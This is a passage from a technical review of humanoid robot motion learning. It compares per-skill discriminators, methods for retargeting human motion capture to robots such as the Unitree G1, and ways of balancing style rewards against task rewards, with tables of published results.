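*SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used this design to teach a humanoid to trap, dribble and shoot a soccer ball. One policy performs all three skills, but each skill has its own recordings and discriminator. The current command selects the discriminator that provides the style reward. When the robot switches skills, the system blends the two skills' rewards over a tenth of a second. The discriminators do not train on motion that spans a switch, because it belongs to neither skill.

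The team then replaced the three discriminators with one and kept the rest of the system.

| Simulated task | Separate discriminators | One discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 95% | 87% |
| Dribble, then shoot | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Trap, dribble past three points, then shoot | 81.7% | 79.3% |

The gain of 8.5 points on the middle task is clear, since Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per method. The gain of 2.4 points on the longest task is small enough to be chance. Other parts of the system mattered far more on that task, where success fell to 30.4 percent without a training schedule that gradually shortened the time between commands. On the real robot, *SkillX* dribbled successfully in 8 of 10 trials and standard AMP in 1 of 10, but that comparison covers the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of any one part.

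Ye and colleagues also control how often each skill appears in training. They assign half of the sampling probability according to recent failure rates and split the other half evenly among the skills. With three skills, each therefore gets between one-sixth and two-thirds of the practice.

Other designers divide their data along different lines:

- *Push the Limit* (2026), on humanoid sprinting and cornering, has four skills, each with its own discriminator and reference set.
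- *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) sorts 90 clips of people dodging into left, right, forward and backward, with one discriminator for each direction.
- *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one discriminator for getting up and another for locomotion. The second also receives the commanded speed, so it can favor walking or running as appropriate.
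- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning*, separate walking from fall recovery and use different recordings for each.

A single discriminator can also take the label as an input. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) used this design to reduce mode collapse. However, labels do not guarantee success, as the humanoid made only 1 percent of its shots in Ye and colleagues' own implementation of a similar method.

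Li and colleagues point out that labels only limit mode collapse to within each class. The clips in *Humanoid Dodgeball* include, by design, several ways to dodge in each direction, some upright and some with the head and torso lowered, but a policy could still learn only one per direction. Preventing that would take finer labels, which would require more decisions about which differences matter.

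### Whether clips are easier to inspect than coefficients

Defenders of motion data can argue that choosing clips, though still a form of specification, is more transparent than writing reward terms. Anyone can see a limp in a clip, but few people could predict a gait from a joint-acceleration penalty of −2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

There is some practical support for this. *MimicKit* includes a viewer that plays clips before training. Lee and colleagues chose their filter limits by looking at motions along each range to see what a limit would exclude, without training a policy. *Movens-Zero* (2026), which builds robot motions from internet videos, gives each clip a permanent identity that links the source video, the recovered human motion, the robot version and the record of its execution, so an engineer can trace a suspect clip back through each step.

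This evidence shows that people can inspect motion data, but not that they find faults in it faster than in a list of coefficients. None of these projects reports a direct test, which would involve giving engineers gaits with faults caused by either the motion data or the coefficients and measuring how long they took to find the causes.

The advantage also shrinks as datasets grow. Watching AMP's largest dataset once takes about seven minutes. *PHUMA*'s 73 hours would take nearly two 40-hour weeks, and *SONIC*'s 611 hours about 15 weeks. At that scale, engineers have to rely on samples and automatic filters, and those filters also use numerical limits.

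Some faults in a dataset can't be found by watching its clips. When Mo and colleagues copied the walking clips 100 times, they increased the share of walking in the dataset without changing how any clip looked. Missing behaviors can't be seen in the existing clips either. Finding either fault requires counting the clips of each type and listing what the robot needs to do.

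## Errors introduced when human motion is fitted to a robot

A robot trains on a version of the human recording that software has converted to fit the robot's body, a step known as retargeting. The Unitree G1, for example, is 1.27 meters tall and differs from any performer in limb proportions, joint ranges and mass. Retargeting has to account for all these differences and can add faults that were not in the recording, so a clip that looks flawless in a viewer can still be a bad training target.

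### From human poses to robot poses

Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, describe a widely used method, General Motion Retargeting (GMR). It works in five steps:

1. A person pairs parts of the human skeleton with parts of the robot, generally the torso, head, legs, feet, arms and hands, and can weight the position and orientation errors of each pair.
2. The program rotates the human parts to line up with the robot's when both are in a rest pose.
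3. It scales the human positions to the robot's size, using a separate hand-set factor for each part.
4. For each frame, it searches for a robot pose that comes close to the scaled targets without passing any joint limit. Engineers call this search inverse kinematics.
5. It finds the lowest point that the robot reaches in the whole clip and shifts the clip vertically so that this point touches the floor.

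The search in step 4 minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors over the paired parts:

Σ wᴿ ‖R_human ⊖ R_robot(q)‖² + Σ wᵖ ‖p_target − p_robot(q)‖²

Here q is the robot's pose, R is the orientation of a part and p is its position. GMR runs the search twice per frame. The first run matches all orientations but only the positions of the hands and feet. The second starts from that result and matches every position, using different weights.

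Step 3 causes much of the trouble. Araújo and colleagues traced most of the faults in older methods to scaling. GMR's own formula for part b is:

p_target = (h / h_ref) × [s_b (p_b − p_root) + s_root p_root]

Here h is the performer's height, h_ref is the height of the person for whom the designer chose the factors s, and the root is the pelvis. While a foot is planted, p_b stays constant as the pelvis moves forward, so the foot's target moves at (h / h_ref)(s_root − s_b) times the speed of the pelvis. If the factors are 0.9 for the root and 0.8 for the foot, and a person of the reference height walks at 1 meter per second, the planted foot's target slides at 10 centimeters per second.

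Scaling by the height ratio can also introduce errors. A short performer's limbs are already short, and the formula shrinks them again. If limb length is proportional to height, the targets for a person of 1.5 meters lie only (1.5/1.8)² = 0.69 times as far from the pelvis as those for a person of 1.8 meters, although the robot's size is the same. While building their PHUMA dataset, Lee and colleagues found that GMR made the robot crouch when the performer was short, even if that person stood upright. Tall performers produced targets that were out of reach, so the robot's knees locked and its feet left the ground.

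### Why the robot may be unable to follow

None of these steps involves force. The search accounts for the robot's joint limits, but not for how strong its motors are or whether it would fall over. GMR's search also has no term to keep one leg from passing through the other.

Contact with the floor depends on a single vertical shift of the whole clip, so one frame that dips 10 centimeters too low leaves the rest floating 10 centimeters too high. When Lee and colleagues measured GMR's output, no foot in contact was more than 1 centimeter below the floor, but only 14.7 percent of frames passed the matching test for floating. In *ReActor*, Müller, Serifi and colleagues (2026) ran GMR without a height correction, and parts of the robot were more than 1 centimeter below the floor in 53 percent of frames, by 2.7 centimeters on average.

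The search can also get stuck on a pose that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists, because it works in small steps from the previous frame's answer. *Make Tracking Easy* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening with GMR as a person smoothly raises and lowers an arm. In the reference motion, the robot's shoulder reached a joint limit and stayed there for about 0.4 seconds while the human arm moved on. It then swung about 1.5 radians (86 degrees) in 0.2 seconds to catch up.

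### Four versions of the same 21 clips

Araújo and colleagues tested how much such faults matter. They converted 21 clips from the motion-capture dataset LAFAN1 for the G1, using GMR and two older open-source methods, PHC and ProtoMotions. The clips ranged from walking to kung fu and lasted from 5 seconds to a little over 2 minutes. A fourth version of each clip came from Unitree, the robot's manufacturer, which has not published its method.

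They then trained a separate policy for every version of every clip, using BeyondMimic with the same settings throughout. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the end of the clip without its height or orientation straying too far from the reference. The table gives success rates over 100 trials per policy, run in a different simulator from the one used in training.

| Clip | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree |
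|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dance 5 | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| Running with stops | 74% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 21 clips | 89.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 99.9% |

On the other 17 clips, every policy succeeded in at least 99 percent of trials. The failures were few but severe, and Araújo and colleagues matched them to three visible faults:

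- **Ground penetration.** PHC's versions of the two failed dances sank into the floor, by 60 centimeters in one case.
- **Self-intersection.** In ProtoMotions' version of the run, the robot's legs passed through each other.
- **Sudden jumps in joint angles.** GMR's version of Dance 5 had abrupt changes at the waist during a 10-second stretch.

Some of the penetration may come from the height correction used on PHC's clips. PHC normally shifts a clip by its lowest point, as GMR does, but this left some clips floating by 30 centimeters or more. Araújo and colleagues therefore shifted PHC's clips by the average height of the lowest body part, which puts some frames below the floor whenever that height varies.

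The choice of first frame also affected success. On one turning clip, policies trained on Unitree's files succeeded in 47 percent of trials when the motion began at its original first frame and in all of them when it began 49 frames later. A poor starting frame can therefore reduce success as much as a poor conversion. The table uses the later start for this clip and one other.

### Whether penalties had been hiding bad data

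Earlier teams had trained working robots on PHC's output. Araújo and colleagues argue that those teams compensated with extensive reward engineering and by varying the simulator's physics during training. They hypothesize that enough of this work can remove most of the effects of bad retargeting, and that retargeting quality matters a great deal without it.

The experiment supports the second half of the claim but does not test the first, because it did not include a policy trained on the same faulty clips with a heavily engineered reward. That comparison would show how much the hand-written reward terms had compensated for faults in the clips.

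Penalties in the reward could hide errors in the reference motion. If a planted foot slides in the reference, the tracking reward favors sliding, but a large enough penalty on sliding makes the robot plant its foot. The engineer sees a good step and has no reason to inspect the data. In such cases, the penalty seems to describe good walking but is compensating for an error in the reference motion. BeyondMimic still penalizes abrupt actions and contact between the robot's own parts, so it offers some protection against two of the three faults above.

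Large faults in the reference motion are harder to mask with penalties. If a reference runs 60 centimeters below the floor, a robot that dances perfectly on the floor is still 60 centimeters above the reference, which can end the trial regardless of the penalties. Most likely, hand-written terms masked sliding and jitter, and engineers had to discard or repair the worst clips.

### PHUMA's comparison of six methods

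Lee and colleagues reached an apparently different conclusion. They converted the same large collection of motions in six ways and trained one policy on each result. Two of the methods were plain inverse kinematics and GMR. The other four build on shape-adaptive inverse kinematics (SINK), which first reshapes a model of the human body to the robot's proportions and then applies the recorded joint angles to it. They added terms to SINK one at a time, for joint limits, floor contact and sliding feet, and called the complete version PhySINK.

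In the table, a frame counts as faithful if joint positions are within 10 centimeters of the human motion and limb orientations are within 10 degrees. The floor column gives the share of frames in which a foot in contact was no more than 1 centimeter below the floor, and the sliding column gives the share in which a foot in contact moved at less than 10 centimeters per second.

| Method | Faithful | Not below floor | Not sliding | Success, test motions | Success, separate videos |
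|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inverse kinematics | 27.6% | 47.8% | 59.7% | 70.5% | 68.5% |
| GMR | 56.3% | 100.0% | 67.7% | 84.0% | 75.2% |
| SINK | 94.8% | 14.9% | 55.4% | 89.1% | 79.0% |
| SINK with joint limits | 94.9% | 14.8% | 55.6% | 87.0% | 78.6% |
| The same with floor contact | 94.9% | 97.2% | 53.6% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| PhySINK | 94.8% | 96.8% | 89.7% | 89.9% | 81.7% |

SINK beat GMR even though the feet in its motions were usually below the floor. Fixing the floor contact then added only 2 to 3 points, and fixing the foot sliding added little more. Lee and colleagues conclude that fidelity to the human motion matters most and that further physical corrections bring diminishing returns.

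The paper's own follow-up tests weaken this conclusion. The team had prepared the test motions with PhySINK, which favors policies trained on similar data. Among policies trained on the AMASS motion-capture collection, those using SINK beat those using plain inverse kinematics by 23 points on the test motions (76.2 to 52.8 percent). When the team prepared the test motions with GMR instead and raised the allowed error from 0.15 to 0.5 meters, the lead fell to about 1 point, and SINK fell slightly behind on the separate videos. PhySINK still came first on both sets. Because the references and the tolerance changed together, it is unclear which change closed the gap.

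Lee and colleagues also removed one term at a time from the full method and averaged the results over three training runs. Success on the separate videos fell from 90.2 percent to 84.5 without the floor term, 85.8 without the joint-limit term and 88.2 without the sliding term. Floor contact therefore matters more than the first comparison suggested, although removing the floor term also lowered fidelity by 3 points.

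### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies mostly measure different things. Araújo and colleagues trained one policy per clip and tested it on that same clip, so a single bad stretch could ruin the result. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on tens of thousands of clips, where one fault has little influence, and tested it on references they had already cleaned.

The faults also differed in size. Lee and colleagues counted any foot more than 1 centimeter below the floor. A policy can probably ignore an error of 2 centimeters by stepping normally, but it cannot ignore one of 60 centimeters. Both results fit the explanation that small physical faults do little harm and large ones ruin training. Araújo and colleagues' data also suggest this, since policies trained well on most of their clips under every method.

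Two studies disagree about how faithfully GMR reproduces human motion. Araújo and colleagues showed short clips to 20 people, who judged GMR's output closer to the human motion than that of PHC or ProtoMotions. Lee and colleagues found that barely half of GMR's frames were faithful. The range of body sizes in their data probably explains part of this low figure, because GMR adjusts for body size with a formula based on height. Their fidelity measure also resembles the quantity that SINK minimizes.

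Fidelity to the human motion needs its own measure because success rates alone can favor a bad conversion. For example, if a program converted every dance into standing still, a robot could follow the result almost every time.

### How far the errors have shrunk

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated some of these faults with a neural network that converts whole motion sequences at once instead of searching for each pose. They trained it first on a large set of GMR's results, then on about 30,000 pairs of human and robot motions. To make the pairs, they had policies track GMR's output in a physics simulator and recorded how the robot moved.

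| Share of frames with the fault | GMR | PHUMA's method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint jumps by more than 0.5 radians | 0.11% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Body parts collide | 1.91% | 4.95% | 0.87% |
| A joint is within 0.05 radians of its limit | 43.21% | 21.32% | 16.80% |

Policies trained on the network's references completed 82 of 92 test motions, compared with 76 for PHUMA's method and 74 for GMR. Nearly all of the gain came from short motions. The network also smooths jitter in its input, which helps with motion reconstructed from video. This smoothing could also remove unusual but intended movements, but Zhao and colleagues did not test for that.

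*ReActor* goes further by converting the motion inside the simulator. A policy learns to imitate the human motion with the robot's body, while a second process adjusts the offsets between paired body parts. The resulting reference motions for the G1 had no measured penetration of the floor or of the robot's own body. Tracking policies trained on them succeeded 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for GMR and 95.5 percent for OmniRetarget, another recent method. GMR had no height correction in this test, so its figure understates its performance.

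Retargeting has also become faster. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (Marew, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents FRDV, which keeps the frame-by-frame search but adds hard constraints that prevent the robot from passing through the floor or its own body. FRDV converts 9,156 frames per second with 20 parallel workers and 677 with one, compared with 48 for GMR. With 20 workers, it converts the more than four hours of motion in LAFAN1 in about a minute.

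Marew and colleagues trained a policy on each of 17 LAFAN1 clips. Success rates exceeded 98 percent on 16 clips with FRDV's references and on 13 with GMR's. On the remaining clip, which shows a person falling and getting up, FRDV scored 0 percent while GMR and ProtoMotions scored 100. On another clip of a fall and recovery, FRDV scored 100 percent and the other two scored 0. Marew and colleagues suspect the early-termination rule, which a rapid fall can trigger before the robot can recover. If they are right, this kind of failure has as much to do with that rule as with retargeting.

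FRDV also has an optional check in which a controller tries to follow the converted motion in a full physics simulation with the robot's real torque limits. Marew and colleagues drop motions the controller cannot follow and can use the simulated movement as a corrected reference. On one 26-second dance, this lowered the trained policy's average position error from 103 to 87 millimeters. The check is slow, so they recommend it only for doubtful clips.

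Success rates for ordinary movement on flat ground have little room to improve. *OTRetarget* (2026) reports that, on ten clips, policies succeeded 98.8 percent of the time with its own method and 97.2 percent with OmniRetarget. Falls and stairs are still hard. In *Unified Motion Retargeting for Humanoids with Learned Point Cloud Correspondence*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2026) match the whole surface of the body instead of a few chosen parts. In a second simulator, their policies completed 95 percent of trials on fighting clips but 35 percent on falling and getting up, where policies trained on Unitree's files completed 47 percent. On stairs, their method reached 44 percent, compared with 11 percent for OmniRetarget.

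### Whether this is the same kind of error as a wrong reward term

Retargeting has the same structure as a hand-written reward. A designer writes a weighted sum, and a program finds the pose that scores best. The tracking reward is then highest when the robot matches that pose, so a mistake in the weighted sum changes which behavior gets the most reward.

These faults take the same forms as faults in a reward. SINK had no term for floor contact, and adding one raised the share of frames that passed the floor test from 15 to 97 percent. Engineers repair rewards in the same way, by adding a missing penalty. GMR uses the lowest point in a clip as a proxy for the floor, so one bad frame makes the estimate inaccurate. Araújo and colleagues used the same GMR weights for every clip and acknowledge that motions such as Dance 5 may need different ones.

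Whether such a fault is reward misspecification depends on whether the robot can reproduce it. If a conversion makes the robot crouch, a policy can learn the crouch perfectly and earn a high score for behavior that nobody wanted. That is misspecification in the full sense, and it does not show up in the success rate. If the reference is 60 centimeters underground, the robot cannot follow it, so training fails visibly. The shoulder that stuck at its limit was a search failure, because the formula scored a better pose higher but the search did not find it.

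Retargeting errors are also harder for a policy to exploit than gaps in a loose reward. The policy can search for those gaps over billions of training steps, but it usually cannot alter a reference motion that the designers fixed in advance. *ReActor* is a partial exception because its references shift toward what the robot manages to do, within limits its designers set.

The newer methods still use hand-set numbers. FRDV weights its tracking, posture and smoothness terms, and Cao and colleagues weight regions of the body. Zhao and colleagues trained their simulated experts with penalties for abrupt actions and unwanted contacts. *ReActor* has 14 weighted terms, including penalties on torque, jerky actions and an artificial force that helps hold the robot up. Müller and colleagues found that the weight on the force penalty was the most sensitive setting, because a high value makes difficult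 motions fail and a low one permits movements that the robot could not perform unaided. Engineers once put several of these terms in the walking reward, but the terms now shape the data before the tracking policy starts to learn.

These errors are easier to find and fix in the motion data than in the reward. An engineer can measure a foot's depth below the floor or a jump in a joint angle before training, and can convert a whole dataset again in minutes. Finding the same fault through a reward term takes a training run and someone to watch the result.

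## What happens when style and task disagree

Even a clean recording, well fitted to the robot, can show the wrong movement for the situation. If someone shoves a walking robot, it may have to step sideways and throw out an arm to stay up, and a clip of steady walking contains neither movement. In *Predictive Style Matching*, Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this conflict on a simulated G1. They trained one policy with a locomotion reward alone, and others with the same reward plus a term for tracking the upper body in a recorded clip. Under the same pushes, the tracking policies fell in 21.5 percent of trials and the locomotion-only policy in 4.1 percent. The tracking policies did worst under sideways pushes, where a recovery looks least like the clip.

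When nobody pushed them, the tracking policies also moved most like the human. A designer who adds a style reward to a task reward therefore has to decide how many extra falls to accept for a natural arm swing. The designer makes this decision by choosing the style weight, even without thinking of it in those terms.

### The style weight as an exchange rate

Escontrela and colleagues weighted task reward at 0.35 and style reward at 0.65, so an extra 0.1 of style reward adds 0.065 to the total. A change in movement that earns this 0.1 raises the total if it reduces task reward by less than 0.065 / 0.35 = 0.186. The same calculation gives very different limits for other systems.

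| System | Task weight | Style weight | Task reward worth giving up for 0.1 of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMimic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.233 |
| Escontrela and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.186 |
| AMP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Choi and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.011 |

The task rewards differ in size and content, so the last column cannot be used to rank the systems. It does show that each pair of weights sets how much task reward makes up for a given loss of style reward. Choi and colleagues chose their weights so that following the walking command would remain the main objective.

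A fixed weight trades task against style at the same rate in every situation, including ones where the recordings don't help. *ReLoco* (2026), a controller for walking and getting up after a fall, weights task and style equally, but uses a hand-chosen threshold to switch the style reward off when the robot is upright and the commanded movement is small.

AMP decouples the specification of the task from that of the style, as Peng and colleagues wrote in 2021, in the sense that one motion prior can serve many tasks. But the policy is trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards, so when they conflict, the style weight determines the trade-off.

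Some designers find reward weights easier to choose with a motion prior. *T-GMP* reports that adding a style reward made its policy much less sensitive to the reward weights. This is plausible when the recordings suit the task, because many different weights then produce nearly the same gait. The *T-GMP* reward still has four weights, one each for the task, smooth and plausible movement, style, and footholds.

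### Why even a small style weight moves the best policy

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, J_T for its expected task return, J_S for its expected style return and w for the style weight. Training with a fixed weight maximizes:

J(θ) = (1 − w) J_T(θ) + w J_S(θ)

In *Task-Centric Policy Optimization from Misaligned Motion Priors*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the data misaligned if every policy with the best possible task return moves differently from the recordings by at least some fixed amount. They state in Theorem 3.7 that with misaligned data, no policy that is best for the task is also best for this sum, for any w between 0 and 1.

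Their printed proof compares a task-optimal policy with one that has better style. Switching to the other policy loses task return and gains style return, and the proof concludes that a large enough gain outweighs the loss. It never shows that any policy offers a large enough gain. A standard argument about small steps fills this gap, but it needs three assumptions about the task optimum θ*:

- Both returns are smooth functions of the parameters near θ*.
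- θ* is an interior point, so the parameters can move a little in any direction.
- The style return has a nonzero gradient g at θ*, so some small change improves style.

At a smooth interior maximum, the gradient of the task return is zero. Now take a step of size η in the direction g. If L and M are upper limits on how sharply the task and style returns curve, then:

change in J_T ≥ −(L/2) η² ‖g‖²

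change in J_S ≥ η ‖g‖² − (M/2) η² ‖g‖²

The possible task loss shrinks with the square of the step, while the style gain shrinks only in proportion to it. Combining the two lines gives:

change in J ≥ η ‖g‖² [w − ((1 − w)L + wM) η/2]

The bracket is positive for any step smaller than 2w / ((1 − w)L + wM). Some step therefore improves the sum no matter how small w is, so θ* cannot maximize it.

The third assumption does not follow from misalignment. Suppose a robot's legs are too short for any human gait, and the most human-looking gait it can manage is also the best for the task. That gait differs from the data, so the data count as misaligned, but it maximizes both returns and therefore their sum, so the theorem as stated is false for this robot. The theorem holds if the style gradient is nonzero at every task-optimal policy, which seems likely in practice because the best gait for a task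 would rarely also be the best for style.

It follows from the argument that the best policy shifts, but not how far. Suppose a robot should travel at 1.5 meters per second but has recordings of people walking at 1.0. At speed v, its task return is 1 − (v − 1.5)² and its style return is 1 − (v − 1)². With weights of 1 − w on task and w on style, the weighted sum is highest at v = 1.5 − 0.5w, where the task loss is 0.25w². A style weight of 0.1 slows the robot to 1.45 meters per second and lowers the task return by 0.0025. A weight of 0.5 slows it to 1.25 and lowers the task return by 0.0625, which is 25 times as much. The A1 falls 4 to 10 percent short of its commanded speed, which is consistent with a shift of this kind.

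The shape of the task reward matters too. If the task return were 1 − |v − 1.5|, with a sharp peak at the commanded speed, even a small deviation would lower the return proportionally, and the best speed would stay at exactly 1.5 until the style weight passed 0.5. The exponential rewards common in walking are flat at the top, so the best speed can shift at lower style weights.

### Eight tasks on a humanoid

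Zheng and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated G1 with eight combinations of task and motion data. They compared training on the task reward alone, AMP with a medium and a full style weight, and their own method, Task-Centric Motion Priors, which is meant to put the task first. The table lists the task returns, with the paper's rating of how well the data suit the task in the second column.

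| Task | Data | Task only | AMP, medium | AMP, full | Task-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural walking | Aligned | 293 | 218 | 122 | 320 |
| Walking with a dog-like gait | Aligned | 360 | 305 | 57 | 375 |
| Navigating to a goal | Mildly misaligned | 8.7 | 5.7 | −54 | 11.8 |
| Tracking a motion | Mildly misaligned | 34 | 22 | −28 | 33 |
| Punching a target | Mildly misaligned | 23.1 | 10.8 | −62 | 20.9 |
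| Punching without a target | Severely misaligned | 18.7 | 4.5 | −20 | 17.1 |
| Tracking with harder commands | Severely misaligned | 32 | 20 | −18 | 31 |
| Walking on the knees | Severely misaligned | 282 | 268 | 91 | 320 |

Both AMP settings lowered the task return on all eight tasks, and the full weight always lowered it more, which is consistent with the argument about mixing. But the size of the loss did not match the ratings of how well the data fit each task. The medium weight reduced the return by 26 percent for natural walking and by only 5 percent for knee walking, even though only natural walking was rated as fitting the data. The ratings are also unreliable, since a second table in the paper lists tracking with harder commands as aligned.

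The task-first method beat task-only training on four tasks, so task-only training had not found the best policy on those tasks. The gain probably came from the recordings guiding the search toward better movements. On the other four tasks, the task-first method scored slightly lower, but only the gap for punching a target is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

These results are weaker evidence against AMP than they appear in the table. Zheng and colleagues chose the baselines' settings, and their list of settings omits the weights behind "medium" and "full". Medium AMP also moved less smoothly than the task-only policy on seven of the eight tasks. For natural walking, its smoothness score was −1.01, compared with −0.79 for the task-only policy (closer to zero is better). On the A1, AMP had the opposite effect and removed a violent vibration. Zheng and colleagues say that strong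 imitation signals often cause jitter, which engineers then suppress with larger penalties on actions. An AMP baseline with such penalties might have done better.

On the discriminator score, which measures style, the task-first method tied medium AMP at 108 for natural walking and scored lower than medium AMP on the other seven tasks. For the dog-like gait, it scored 76, compared with 88 for medium AMP and 121 for full AMP. The paper lists no discriminator scores for the task-only policies, but it charts their style alongside that of the other methods, on a scale normalized separately for each task.

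### Limiting style to changes that do not hurt the task

The task-first method works on gradients rather than rewards. In each round of training, the program estimates g_T, the direction in parameter space that most improves the task return, and g_S, the direction that most improves the style return. The two conflict when their inner product is negative, because a small step along g_S then lowers the task return. Zheng and colleagues want the step that most improves style without lowering the task return to first order.

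Their paper gives the update in several inconsistent forms. A two-parameter example shows how they differ. Let g_T = (1, 0) and g_S = (−2, 1), so that improving style partly opposes the task. The last two columns give the rate at which each return changes along the step.

| Rule | Step | Task | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Most style without lowering the task, the stated aim | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |
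| Full task step plus the part of the style step that does not oppose it, used in the proofs | (1, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| Formula in the printed algorithm | (0.1, 0.3) | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Equal weights sacrifice the task here, and none of the three versions of the new rule does. They differ in how much they favor the task. The printed algorithm mixes the gradients as α g_T + (1 − α) g_S, with:

α = ⟨g_S, g_S − g_T⟩ / ‖g_T − g_S‖², limited to the range from 0 to 1

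The method picks the shortest possible mixture of the task and style gradients. The formula is symmetric, so swapping the two labels would leave the step unchanged. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest mixture is zero and training stops, even if the task return could still rise. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the method therefore compromises between the two goals rather than strictly putting task before style.

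The method removes the fixed mixing weight. Zheng and colleagues report that α stayed near zero when the data suited the task and rose during training when the data did not. A hand-set style coefficient of 0.5 remains, and it can still affect the result because the formula depends on the length of the style gradient as well as its direction.

### Weights that a user can change after training

Another approach keeps the weights but makes them easy to change after training. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) gave the policy its reward weights as an input. The reward has seven parts: six measure tracking and one measures smoothness. Each training trial draws a random set of weights, so the policy learns to behave under all of them. A user can then change the weights and see the new behavior at once.

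The team at Disney Research used this to make a two-legged robot perform a double pirouette. No single setting worked for the whole motion, because the robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build up its spin and a higher weight on smoothness at the end. Finding the settings took about a day of trials on the robot. Training a policy takes five days, so retraining for each attempt would have been impractical.

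Training a policy to cover every combination of weights removes the need to guess the weights before training, but it adds a scale for every term that must be set by hand before training. These scales differ between characters. The penalty on changes in action has a scale of 0.00001 for a simulated humanoid and 1.5 for the robot. Covering every combination also slows learning, and a policy trained on one fixed set of weights earned more reward in the same number of steps.

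Alegre and colleagues then trained a second policy to choose the weights from moment to moment, with a discriminator's score as its reward. This lowered the average joint error from 10.02 to 9.55 degrees. But the chosen weights depended on how many frames of motion the discriminator received at a time. With 2 frames, the second policy put more weight on velocity, and with 30 it put more on the lower body and feet. The designers therefore still influenced the weights through the number of frames they chose.

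*One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) lets a user rebalance five style terms on a G1, including arm swing, step width and energy use. The task weight stays at 0.3 and the style terms share a total weight of 1.0, so the user cannot change the balance between style and task, which matters most when the two disagree.

### Separate trials for imitation and for the goal

Wang, Mungai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, train one policy on two kinds of trial so that no trial combines a tracking reward with a goal reward. In an imitation trial, the robot starts in a pose from a recorded motion and earns a reward for tracking that motion. In a goal trial, the start and the goal are random, and the robot earns a reward for reaching the goal. Both kinds of trial have the same penalties for jerky or forceful movement. The policy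 receives only the robot's state and the goal's position, so it does not need the recording after training.

The team trained a G1 to walk up to a box and jump onto it, to climb onto it, and to climb down from it. They used a single video for each skill. The table gives success rates in simulation when the robot started away from its usual position, by up to 2 meters forward or back for the first two skills.

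| Method | Jump onto box | Climb onto box | Climb down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the recording | 17% | 57% | 90% |
| Hand-written task reward only | 54% | 53% | 91% |
| Both kinds of trial | 62% | 76% | 98% |

The tracking policy often failed because it tried to realign the robot with the recording. For example, if the robot started too close to the box, it would abruptly jump backward. The combined policy didn't have to match the recording's timing, but it followed the recorded motion less closely. Its joint error when climbing down from the usual position was 3.43, compared with 1.75 for the tracking policy.

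This method removes the style weight from the reward formula, but the share of imitation trials takes over much of its role. If p is that share, the policy maximizes:

p J_imitation(θ) + (1 − p) J_goal(θ)

Using a different reward in each kind of trial still optimizes a weighted sum of the two. It should cause less conflict than adding the rewards within every trial, because the two kinds of trial mostly cover different situations and the policy can behave differently in each. Where the situations overlap, the policy has no input indicating which reward applies.

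In *HuMBLE*, Zhang and colleagues varied the proportion of imitation trials to goal trials. More imitation trials brought the robot's walk closer to the human data, and more goal trials made it follow velocity commands better. They chose an even split as a compromise.

Wang and colleagues also had to design a training schedule. Training starts with mostly imitation and an artificial force that helps hold the robot in position, then shifts toward goal trials as tracking improves. When they used the final mixture from the beginning, the robot never succeeded at jumping or climbing onto the box. The starting and final mixtures, the strength of the artificial force and the tracking score that ends the assistance are all new choices.

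### Corrections on top of an imitating policy

Style and task often disagree on rough ground, because most recordings show people or animals on flat floors. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, warn that AMP's mode collapse and sensitivity to settings get worse on terrain where the robot must move very differently from the data. Their humanoid instead tracks a gait blended from a few recorded walking cycles. The four tracking terms have weights of only 0.05 to 0.10, while hand-written terms for lifting the foot and not tripping have weights of 20 and 30. The units differ, but the reward clearly relies on the hand-written terms to handle obstacles.

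Zhang, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Priors Reimagined*, used a different approach with ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They first trained a policy to imitate animals walking, pacing and cantering on flat ground, then froze it. They then trained a second policy to reach goals on stairs, slopes and boxes. This policy selects which movement the frozen policy performs and adds a correction to each of the 12 joint targets. The task reward has no style term, but it includes a weighted penalty on the sum of the squared corrections.

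The team trained six versions with penalty weights from 0 to 100. With weights above 10, the robot had trouble with high steps and steep slopes. With weights below 0.001, it climbed well but lost the animal gait even on flat ground. The penalty weight therefore acts as a style weight, but it is easy to set because the usable range covers about four orders of magnitude. With a weight of 0.1, the finished policy climbed stairs with 25-centimeter steps in 84 of 100 simulated trials. A policy trained from scratch with the same reward, apart from the corrections, tended to jump instead of walking.

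The penalty also now measures distance from the frozen policy's commands rather than from the recorded motion. On stairs, a small correction might spoil the gait and a large one might preserve it, but the penalty would still be lower for the small one. The second policy tended to use only one of the three gaits and rely on corrections for everything else, which is another case of mode collapse.

### Style targets that depend on the situation

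Style and task conflict partly because the robot is compared with the wrong recordings. Imitating a recording of a stroll doesn't help a robot that has to sprint. Some designers choose by hand which recordings apply when. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* uses a fixed rule based on the robot's state to switch between its two discriminators, and applies the same style weight to both.

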